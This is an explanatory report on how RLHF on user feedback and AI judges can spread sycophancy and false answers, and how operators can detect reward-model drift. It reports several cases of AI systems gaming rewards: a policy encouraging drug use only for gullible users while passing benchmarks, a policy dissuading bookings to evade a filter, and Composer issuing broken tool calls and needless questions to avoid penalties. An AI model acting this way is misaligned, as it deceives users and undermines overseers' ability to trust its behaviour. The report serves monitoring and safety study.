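Another experiment tested whether the policy would treat some users differently. In simulated therapy conversations, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded that encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage these users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

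The numerical model shows how false answers could follow the same pattern as harmful encouragement, though the two are different. Suppose 2% of users approve 90% of false answers, the others approve 30%, and everyone approves 60% of true answers. If the policy can distinguish the groups, after five rounds the share of false answers rises from 20% to 65% for the small group and falls below 1% for everyone else. The overall share falls to about 2%, so an average over all users would show a large improvement.

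Standard tests can miss such behaviour too. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the policy scored no differently from the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in general safety data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. In the numerical illustration, by contrast, a small amount of checked data has a large effect. This may be because the checked answers there concern the same question the policy gets wrong, whereas the safety data came from other conversations.

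Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they had built the tasks so that harmful or deceptive answers would earn better ratings. Their results are good evidence that training can teach models to give such answers when users reward them, but they do not show how often real users reward them.

### AI judges that share the policy's errors

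A developer can replace users with an AI judge, which might catch errors that users miss. But the judge may have learned from the same outdated text as the policy. Suppose it approves 90% of responses that give the outdated answer, "China", and 10% of those that give the correct one, "India". The odds of a false answer then grow ninefold each round, so the false share rises from 20% to 69% after one round and 95% after two. If the judge instead favours the true answer by the same margin, the false share falls from 20% to about 3% in one round. The policy therefore moves towards the answers the judge favours, whether or not they are true.

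*Trend 7 — RSI's failure modes are getting characterized*, an online digest of papers on self-improving AI, describes a similar result from *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. According to the digest, a model that repeatedly trains on its own filtered output converges on the verifier's knowledge, and only a perfect verifier would allow indefinite improvement. The digest is brief and secondhand, but its description matches the calculation.

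An AI judge can also remove bad conversations that users approved. Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from claiming false successes, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge had more difficulty recognising as a problem. In the therapy and political tasks, the judge could recognise most of the harmful answers, but some borderline conversations passed the filter, and the policy sometimes still learned to give harmful answers from them.

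The numerical model is misleading about filters because it assumes all false answers are alike. Suppose half of the original false answers are obvious and half are subtle, and the filter removes every obvious one but no subtle ones. A filter that removed approved false answers at random would need to remove only one in seven to stop the growth. This filter initially removes half of them, but users still approve 70% of the subtle ones, so after ten rounds these make up 37% of all answers.

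### Retraining on text that users publish

False answers can also return to training without anyone rating them. For example, a user might publish an article that a model wrote, and a developer might later collect it from the web as training text. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied a simple version in which each round adds new human examples and model-labelled ones to the existing data. They tracked a measure of bias, such as how often a model labels people in photographs as women.

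Their main result limits how far this bias can move from its level in the original human data. If the bias of a newly trained model differs from that of its training data by at most δ, the total change can never exceed

δ(m + k)/m,

however many rounds follow. The result also assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does. For false answers, suppose the original share is 20% and δ is 2 percentage points. The share can then never exceed 24% if half of the new examples come from people, or 30% if a fifth do.

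How the model chooses its output affects δ. If 60% of the training answers are "China", a model that samples from what it has learned will output "China" about 60% of the time. A model that always gives its most probable answer will output "China" every time, so the next training set will contain more of this error. If only 20% of the training answers are "China", always choosing the most probable answer removes the error.

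In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, choosing the most probable output caused more instability than sampling. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences and counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetition. This count does not measure false statements. After 13 rounds, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most probable text. The increase with search exceeded the theoretical limit, probably because δ was not really bounded in that case.

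The theory assumes that new human examples always come from the original distribution, so it doesn't cover cases where the facts change and new human text should differ from the old. It also leaves out selection by users, who might publish the articles they like and discard the rest.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, include both selection and users whose tastes change. In each round, the model produces several outputs, and a user picks one, usually the one closest to their current preferences. The developer retrains on the selected outputs and possibly some reference data. If p_t(x) is the probability of output x in round t, then

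p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · p_t(x) · H_t(x).

Here η is the share of selected outputs in the training data, p_ref is the reference distribution, and H_t(x) measures how much selection raises or lowers the probability of x. In the first round of the numerical illustration, H for a false answer is 0.70/0.62, or about 1.13. In this model, users' preferences also move towards the typical features of the new model's output, so H changes with them.

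Without reference data, the system has many possible end states. If one output, true or false, has a large enough initial lead in both the model's output and users' preferences, it eventually displaces all the others. With two distinct answers, users whose preferences have fully adapted favour whichever one the model gives more often. If the model gives the false answer "China" more often than the correct answer "India", the false answer takes over, even if users had no initial preference for it.

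Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the system has only one end state and reaches it from any starting point. Their proof uses a very conservative bound, under which one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models by at most 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)), where τ measures how consistently users choose the output they prefer. At τ = 1 this is about 139, so the bound alone guarantees stability only if selected outputs make up less than 0.7% of the training data, though stability may well hold at much higher shares. A stable end state can still be inaccurate, because reference data from 2021 would keep feeding the answer "China" back to the model.

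A developer usually also chooses which outputs the model learns from. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse repeated selection by a model's owner and the public. They prove that no scheme based on the Bradley–Terry model can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and make the outcome independent of the starting point. An early lead for a false answer could therefore affect the outcome even if the owner and the public have equal influence.

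### Two theories of why the errors persist

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the learner's model of the world. It treats an AI system as an agent that chooses actions, observes the consequences, and adopts whichever of its possible beliefs best fits them. If none of these beliefs is correct, the agent's own actions may produce data that keeps supporting a false one. For example, a policy that cannot represent the difference between approval and accuracy may agree with users, receive approval, and conclude that agreeing is correct, which gives it a reason to keep agreeing. In other cases, the theory predicts that the system will alternate between honesty and sycophancy without settling on either.

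The theory assumes that the process generating the feedback, including the reward model, never changes. It can therefore explain how a policy gets stuck under a fixed, faulty reward, but not how a reward model drifts or how retraining changes it. It also assumes that the agent eventually chooses whatever is best according to its beliefs, but a policy under a KL penalty keeps giving other answers some of the time, so it continues to receive evidence about them. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six model families matched their predictions, but the assumption of a fixed reward limits what these results can show about repeated retraining.

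The position paper *Rethinking AI Alignment* instead argues that hallucination and harmful behaviour may both come from a fixed reward. It describes a "feedback collapse", in which developers compress complex human values into scores and then freeze them. As circumstances change, the scores lose their connection to truth and morality. The paper proposes training AI systems in social settings, where peers criticise one another and reputations depend on behaviour.

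A frozen reward model can cause drift, which fresh feedback from well-informed users would correct. It does not explain feedback bias, however. In the numerical illustration, users favour the false answer, and frequent retraining spreads it. A frozen reward model also cannot explain every hallucination, since Kalai and colleagues trace some to pretraining, before any reward model exists.

Peer critique helps only if the critics make different mistakes. If eleven critics are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time when they all rely on the same source, and adding more critics doesn't help. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about human feedback, arguing that RLHF treats errors as independent noise around the truth and that an agent trained on feedback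 with shared biases will not converge on users' real goals.

### A reported fall in hallucinations

One study appears to show that biased feedback does not prevent improvement. *Automating RLHF-Based Hallucination Tracking* (Al-Yaychli, Mohammed et al., 2025) reports that hallucination rates in four language models fell from about 50% to below 1% over ten cycles of RLHF, even though the simulated feedback approved 40% of hallucinations.

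The method does not support this conclusion, because the description of the study's program includes no step that updates a model's weights. The study started with 1,000 texts, half of them labelled as hallucinations. In each cycle, the models generated up to five new tokens per text, and a simulated rater changed each hallucination label to "correct" with a probability of 40%. The program saved the new labels for the next cycle and reported the share of texts still marked as hallucinations.

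Relabelling alone would produce the reported fall. If 60% of the hallucination labels remain after each cycle, the rate after t cycles is 50% × 0.6^t, which is 30% after one cycle and 0.3% after ten. The reported rates for the four models were 28.4% to 30.2% after the first cycle, where the paper gives them, and 0.1% to 0.4% at the end.

Al-Yaychli and colleagues also report an "intrinsic" hallucination rate that stayed high in three of the models, and they interpret it as hidden risk. They calculated this rate from a formula that assumes 25% growth per cycle, with an optional correction that slows the growth, and did not measure it from the models' answers. The study therefore provides no evidence that repeated RLHF reduces or increases hallucinations. Its falling curve does show that when a developer counts only the errors raters report, the count can fall as raters approve more false answers,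 even if the model has not changed.

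## Has such a feedback loop been seen in deployed products?

Developers have documented parts of the loop in their products. Users' ratings have made a model more agreeable, reward models have lost accuracy within weeks, and a verbal habit has passed from one model version to the next through reused outputs. No public account documents the whole loop, in which a user approves a false answer and a later version gives that answer more often as a result.

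### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several weighted reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

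This can happen without any signal becoming less accurate. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeable falsehood, while the ratings signal scores the falsehood 1.5 points above the correction. If the ratings have 10% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.75 points. At 50%, the falsehood leads by 0.25 points. Here, the existing bias in the feedback would gain influence over training, which is different from drift.

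OpenAI's checks before launch didn't reveal the problem. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had reacted positively. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, so they were poorly suited to exposing a fault in a reward built from the same ratings.

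By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

In this case, users' ratings entered training and a more agreeable version came out. The causal link between the two is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company reported no experiment that removed only the ratings signal. The rollback also stopped any loop after one step, because a second step would have required training a successor on ratings of the sycophantic version. OpenAI did not say in its review whether the updated model made more false statements. It had hallucination tests, but had used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

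### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the fuller review, it promised to test for sycophancy before launch, offer users an optional early testing phase, and pay more attention to expert testers' impressions. It also said that hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems would be able to block a launch even when A/B results were good.

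OpenAI later acted on some of this. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On an offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The card does not specify whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the policy learning that grader's quirks.

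OpenAI also extended its tests of emotional reliance, which had not been part of its launch process in May 2025. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI ran simulated conversations in which each turn depended on the model's previous answers. It is harder to tell whether the promise about hallucinations changed any decision, because the GPT-5 card reports hallucination rates but gives no rate at which OpenAI would have held back the release.

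ChatGPT continued to use live feedback. GPT-5 launched with a router that chooses between the fast and reasoning models. OpenAI trains the router continuously on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Measured correctness gives the router a signal that does not depend on users' approval.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, retrains on live feedback far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how it updates its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the tests go well. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so most or all of the training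 data is on-policy.

Cursor had earlier used live feedback to train Tab, its code-completion model. Each cycle of releasing a version and collecting data took one and a half to two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the suggestions that disappeared were ones users would have rejected.

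Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B testing of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. They give no margins of error for these results. The first two measures depend on what users noticed and kept, so they are only indirect evidence that the code or Composer's explanations were correct.

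Training also taught Composer two ways of avoiding bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded training examples with broken calls, and Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Penalising a failed attempt makes other outputs more likely, including broken calls, which Cursor never penalised. Cursor corrected this by treating broken calls as negative examples.

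The second exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead. It increasingly did this when an edit was risky, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised excessive questioning. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, though its post does not give the new formula. This is the reverse of the guessing problem in Kang and colleagues' experiments, where the rewards discouraged abstention too strongly.

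Cursor's account therefore documents that users' reactions became training data and changed how later versions behaved. Cursor says it distilled rewards from those reactions, but not whether a learned reward model produces the rewards. It also doesn't report whether users approved false answers or whether Composer gave more of them.

### Do live users make exploits harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward exploitation a greater risk but also easier to detect. In a simulation, a policy that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing outside the benchmark to reveal the cheating. Real users want to finish their work and object when the model fails them, so each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. They reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

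Users express dissatisfaction fairly often. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used about 89,000 real chatbot conversations, of which GPT-4 had labelled about 12% as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. Explicit ratings are much rarer. The paper cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give them, and those users often hold extreme opinions.

Cursor's argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, but exploits are possible precisely when it doesn't. Cursor's examples give the argument limited support, because monitoring revealed the excessive questions and the post doesn't say how the broken tool calls were discovered.

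A plausible false citation is harder to detect with Cursor's two user measures. Suppose Composer recommends a security setting and cites a documentation page that does not exist. If the code runs and the user keeps it without complaint, both measures count the answer as a success.

Suppose also that users keep 70% of such edits when there is no citation. With a false citation, they keep 80% if they don't check it and none if they do. If a share q of users check, they keep 0.8(1 − q) of the edits, so the false citation would earn a higher reward whenever q is below 12.5%, or one user in eight. These figures are invented, but they show why a few users checking citations may not be enough to remove the advantage of false ones.

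The problem is worse when errors appear only after users have given feedback. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, but a mistaken security setting might cause no trouble for months. The simulated travellers in Williams and colleagues' experiments likewise approved bookings before learning that they had failed. Errors are also easier to notice in code than in chat, because a crash exposes many of them immediately, while a false historical date usually has no such effect.

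*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes Meta's experiment with Love reactions from live chat users. The reward model's average scores for ten versions of a chat model had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions those versions received. Yet the researchers found the reward model poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and considered it useful only for tone and style. A reward model can therefore predict how users will react without training the policy to avoid false citations.

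Live users also did not discourage the most strongly optimised policy from ending conversations unnecessarily, since it still gained Love reactions overall. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and their share rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The policy also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The warning signs came from researchers reading the answers and from a separate helpfulness reward model, whose average score fell by 16%.

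### Reward models losing accuracy at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. As new versions went into use, paid annotators compared answers from recent conversations and judged which were more engaging. Meta added these comparisons to its data and retrained the reward model.

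The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators who judged answers to existing conversations. Each column is a batch of comparisons from late 2024.

| Latest training data | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
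| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each of the first three reward models was 11 to 16 points less accurate on the next batch than on the latest batch it was trained on. When annotators themselves chatted with the characters, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Retraining restored accuracy on new batches with little loss on old ones.

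Reward model drift would be expected to cause losses like these, but it may account for only part of them. The September model did about as well on the December batch as on the October one, so there is no sign that it steadily became more outdated. Some of the gap may exist because a reward model does better on any batch included in its training. Separating that advantage from the effect of time would require testing a newer reward model on an older batch left out of its training.

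The twelfth version, V12, also showed signs of overoptimisation in live use. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored V12's answers higher 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But the breadth of user engagement barely changed, and its depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues decided not to use reward models of users' behaviour directly in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, but rarely after an early clarifying question. Meta used predicted thumbs-ups only as extra scores when ranking answers for rejection sampling, so users' approval still had some influence on the next version. The main measures the paper lists include refusals, emojis and preachy tone, but not false statements.

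### A habit that spread between versions

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes something closer to a complete loop, although it involves a verbal habit rather than a false belief. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced much of the behaviour to its optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

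In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. As training made the words more common under the Nerdy prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of the creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

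OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the words, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

This case documents how a faulty reward changed a policy and how that policy's outputs influenced a later version. It does not show users' approval shaping the reward, since OpenAI had designed the signal. The habit was also unusually easy to trace, because a search for "goblin" finds nearly every example, whereas false answers about thousands of subjects are harder to find because they have no single word in common.

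### Hallucination rates across versions

Neither OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update nor Cursor's post compares hallucination rates across versions. OpenAI has published such comparisons elsewhere, and they mostly show improvement. On prompts representing real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that the share of factual claims with errors was 26% lower for the fast version of GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for the reasoning version than for its predecessor, o3. An AI grader with web access judged the claims, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time.

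The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when the models had no web access. GPT-4o hallucinated on 52% of the questions and the fast version of GPT-5 on 47%. In an addendum to the system card, OpenAI repeated this test on two GPT-5 versions from August and October 2025, so developers can compare updates released only weeks apart.

OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the update "directly reflects user feedback", which makes it more relevant to the loop. According to eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*, hallucination rates on OpenAI's tests, which included medicine, law and finance, fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it. Hallucinations can therefore fall in an update that reflects user feedback. But OpenAI may have meant that staff acted on complaints, not that ratings served as a reward. If ratings were used that way, other changes in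 the update could have offset any harm from them.

eWeek also reports a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, in which hallucinations fell by 22.5% with web access and 9.6% without it. Those conversations contain errors that somebody noticed. The loop would spread false answers that users approved, and a test built from their complaints would mostly miss them.

No developer appears to have published hallucination rates for successive versions of a model trained on live user feedback alongside results for a version trained without it. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from a falling rate whether the feedback helped or slowed an improvement caused by other changes.

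## How can the drift be detected?

The average reward is the easiest signal to monitor, but it can't show by itself whether the answers are improving. A score is the answer's true quality plus the reward model's error, so

change in average score = change in average quality + change in average error.

The average reward alone can't show whether quality has improved. If it rises by 0.5, quality may have risen by 0.5 while the reward model's error stayed the same, or quality may have fallen by 0.3 while the error grew by 0.8. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model, for example, received more reward as it stopped giving verdicts. A falling average is also ambiguous, because an outdated reward model can give a corrected answer a lower score.

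### Signals that need no new labels

Developers can compute the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model from the probabilities that both give to the same answers. A rising value is a reason to investigate, but Gao and colleagues' curves peaked at different values for different methods and reward models, so no single value marks the start of harm. The measure also can't detect changes outside the policy, such as changes in its users or in the facts, because its value on any given prompt stays the same unless someone retrains the policy.

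The full distribution of scores is more informative than the average. Liu and colleagues advise operators to track it, along with rejection rates, disagreement between verifiers, and answers that combine a high reward with weak independent validation. If the average stays at 1.0 but the share of answers scoring above 3 rises from 1% to 6%, the policy may have found a feature that the reward model overrates. The spread of scores within one prompt can also change. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed that late in training, as the answers to a prompt become more alike, reward models often give them all nearly identical scores.

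A change in the distribution of reward scores doesn't show what caused it. Scores for different prompts have no common scale, so a month with more coding questions could shift the whole distribution without any change in quality. Running the same prompts through the policy each week removes that cause but leaves several others. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in the model, the retrieval system, the tools, the user feedback loop and the rules for refusals.

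Another approach is to train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Training makes their scores similar on those comparisons, but not necessarily on other responses. If three of them give an obscure composer's biography 1.4, 0.2 and −0.6, at least two of the scores must be wrong. Agreement is less informative, because the models share their labels and usually their pretraining. If all three learned to reward confident wording, they will all overrate a confident falsehood.

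Disagreement between reward models and distance from the training data can also give conflicting indications of whether scores are reliable. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by direct preference optimisation with different strengths of the penalty β. As β rose, the policies' answers moved closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but the reward models disagreed about them more. An operator who monitored only distance would have concluded that the scores were becoming more reliable.

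### Looking inside the models

Some detectors use a model's internal representation of an answer instead of the answer's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) freezes the reward model and trains a second network on typical answers from the policy to predict the activations in one of the reward model's layers. The second network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so a large prediction error marks an unfamiliar answer. If an operator kept retraining the second network on the newest policy's answers, drifted answers would stop producing large errors and would go undetected.

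Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, changed the reward model itself. Theirs compresses each answer into a compact representation S before scoring it, and its training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

Here X is the prompt with its answer, Y is the human preference, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards information that helps predict the preference, and the second penalises anything else that S retains about the answer. (This β is a separate weight, unrelated to the KL penalty.)

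Miao and colleagues found that many answers from overoptimised policies were outliers in this compressed space. Their Cluster Separation Index measures the effect. It groups the policy's answers into clusters and finds the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest answer from the supervised policy, the one before reinforcement learning. If cluster i contains nᵢ answers, the index is

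CSI = Σ nᵢ dᵢ.

For example, if 90 answers are at a distance of 0.5 and 10 are at a distance of 8, the total is 45 + 80 = 125, and the small distant cluster contributes most of it. A sharp rise in the total during training would be a reason to stop.

Miao and colleagues point out that the index is of no use with an ordinary reward model, because the outliers did not appear in reward models without the compression step. The index may also miss a plausible falsehood, such as an invented birth date in a biography, because the false date looks much like a real one, and it might flag a response that uses a new and better format.

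The policy's activations also carry information about preferences. Huang and colleagues found that the policy's hidden states for two answers were more alike when people had chosen both or rejected both than when they had chosen only one. The gap widened in deeper layers, where pairs with more similar hidden states also had closer reward scores.

Huang and colleagues use this finding to update a reward model during training. They did not test whether it could be used to detect drift, and it is unclear how well that would work. The hidden states follow both human preferences, which may favour a false answer, and the reward model's scores, which are what the operator wants to check.

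### An unfamiliarity score based on the rewards

Operators who use someone else's reward model often see only its scores. LeVine and colleagues therefore adapted the energy score, a standard way to recognise unfamiliar inputs in image classification. For two answers with scores r_A and r_B, it is

S = −log(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

A higher value is supposed to mean less familiar text. On pairs with English prompts and translated answers, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 72.8%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen translated pair gets a higher value than a randomly chosen English one, and 50% is chance. The false positive rate was 71.5%, which under the usual convention means that a threshold accepting 95% of the English pairs would also accept 71.5% of the translated ones. The AUROC was 63.1% when LeVine and colleagues translated only the prompts and 77.1% when they translated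 both prompts and answers.

A detector this weak can still show when many answers change at once. If the values are roughly normal, an AUROC of 72.8% means the two groups' averages differ by about 0.86 standard deviations. Comparing 50 answers from each group would usually reveal a difference that large.

The formula has a more serious problem with answers from a policy trained on the same scores. With r_A = 2.0 and r_B = 0.5, as in the population example, S is −2.20. If training raises both scores by 3, S falls to −5.20, so the detector rates the new answers as more familiar than the old ones, even if they earned the extra reward by exploiting an error in the reward model. The detector relies on the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine. LeVine and colleagues tested the detector on translated and damaged text, not on answers from a policy trained to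 score highly.

None of the signals described so far could have revealed that India had passed China. They are all calculated from the prompts, the answers and the models, which can stay the same when a fact changes.

### How many fresh labels does an audit need?

In the simplest audit, the operator draws a random sample of current prompts, has the current policy write two answers to each, and compares which answer the reward model prefers with which one people prefer.

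The number of pairs depends on how small a fall the operator wants to notice. Suppose the accuracy was p₀ = 72% and may have fallen to p₁ = 66%, about the same loss as LeVine and colleagues measured on translated answers. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall. The number of pairs is

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

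The constants are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 360 pairs. The operator should raise the alarm if the reward model ranks 245 or fewer of them correctly.

| Accuracy falls from 72% to | Labelled pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 69% | about 1,410 |
| 66% | about 360 |
| 60% | about 90 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. This assumes the original 72% is known exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 730 pairs.

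A drop in accuracy that affects only part of the traffic is much harder to detect in an overall sample. If accuracy drops from 72% to 66% only for Bengali users, who make up a tenth of the traffic, overall accuracy drops by 0.6 points. Detecting that takes about 35,000 pairs, while a separate audit of Bengali prompts needs only 360. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality on one topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected it, but a monitor that pooled all the topics never did, even when a strong AI judge scored 30% of the traffic.

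Measured accuracy can also fall because the pairs have become harder for people to judge. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer 80% of the time, and the people labelling the pairs make random mistakes on 10% of them. Its measured accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the new policy's answers are so alike that people make mistakes on 20%, the measured accuracy falls to 68%, although the reward model is as good as before. Having two people label some of the pairs would reveal the change, because they would disagree more often.

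### Auditing the answers that score highest

Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, so an audit should include answers that the system has selected. In the earlier example, one answer in a hundred is false, and the reward model always ranks such answers first. A set of 50 random answers from that policy has about a 39% chance of including a false one. If the reward model picks each of the 50 answers from 16 samples, the chance is over 99.9%.

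An operator can also have independent raters score single answers and calculate the correlation with the reward model's scores. Unlike a count of correct rankings, the correlation takes into account the size of the differences between scores. It doesn't detect uniform inflation, because adding 2 to every score leaves it unchanged. It can also fall when the answers become more uniform in quality, even if the reward model's error stays the same. If true quality and the error both have a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If training then reduces the variance in quality to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.45.

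Accuracy and correlation measure truth only if the labels reflect it. To produce such labels, someone has to check claims against current sources, preferably without seeing the reward model's score or the users' ratings. Detecting a rise in the share of false answers from 10% to 15% takes about 250 checked answers, with the same risks of error as before.

### Making each label count for more

An AI judge can check many more answers than people can, and a smaller set of human labels can correct for its errors. Suppose the judge marks 12% of 1,500 answers as false. On another 100 answers, it marks 11 as false, while human checkers mark 18. The judge underestimated the rate on those 100 answers by 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 7% = 19%.

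This is called prediction-powered inference, and it gains precision when the judge usually agrees with people. If the judge found 10 of the 18 false answers and wrongly marked one true answer, the corrected estimate is about as precise as an estimate from 160 human labels alone. The correction works for any judge, but a worse judge saves fewer labels. The 100 answers must be a random sample of the same traffic, so thumbs-up ratings are unsuitable because only a few users give them.

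*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a continuous monitor. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since launch and raises an alarm when that bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. The method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. In the main experiments, the researchers set that limit at 25%, which is high for a system where each alarm might lead to retraining.

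In one experiment, the monitor tracked a small language model as it answered questions. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 unlabelled answers. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a version that used only the true labels. The alarm came earlier, at about step 450, when a better judge, GPT-4.1, supplied the extra labels.

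The delay is long partly because the monitor averages over the whole period since launch. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then doubles, the average takes another 1,000 steps to reach 15%. This kind of monitor is better at detecting lasting deterioration early in a model's use than a sudden problem after a long period of good performance.

### Checking every day without constant false alarms

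*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes how routine monitoring accumulates false alarms, because a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has that risk each time the operator runs it. With independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79% after 30 days and practically 100% after a year. Li ran a common version that repeats the test on a rolling window after each new observation, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the streams that had not changed.

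Anytime-valid tests limit false alarms from repeated checks by accumulating evidence as a bet. For example, an operator starts with a stake of 1 and labels pairs one at a time. The operator multiplies the stake by 0.66/0.72 (about 0.92) if the reward model ranks a pair correctly, and by 0.34/0.28 (about 1.21) if it ranks the pair wrongly. The operator raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. While accuracy remains 72%, the expected stake stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks.

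If accuracy has fallen to 66%, the stake reaches 20 after about 350 pairs on average, roughly the size of the single audit. But the stake shrinks during a long stable period. After 500 pairs at 72%, it is typically less than 2% of its original value, so the same fall would take much longer to detect. Farran's method deals with this by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times.

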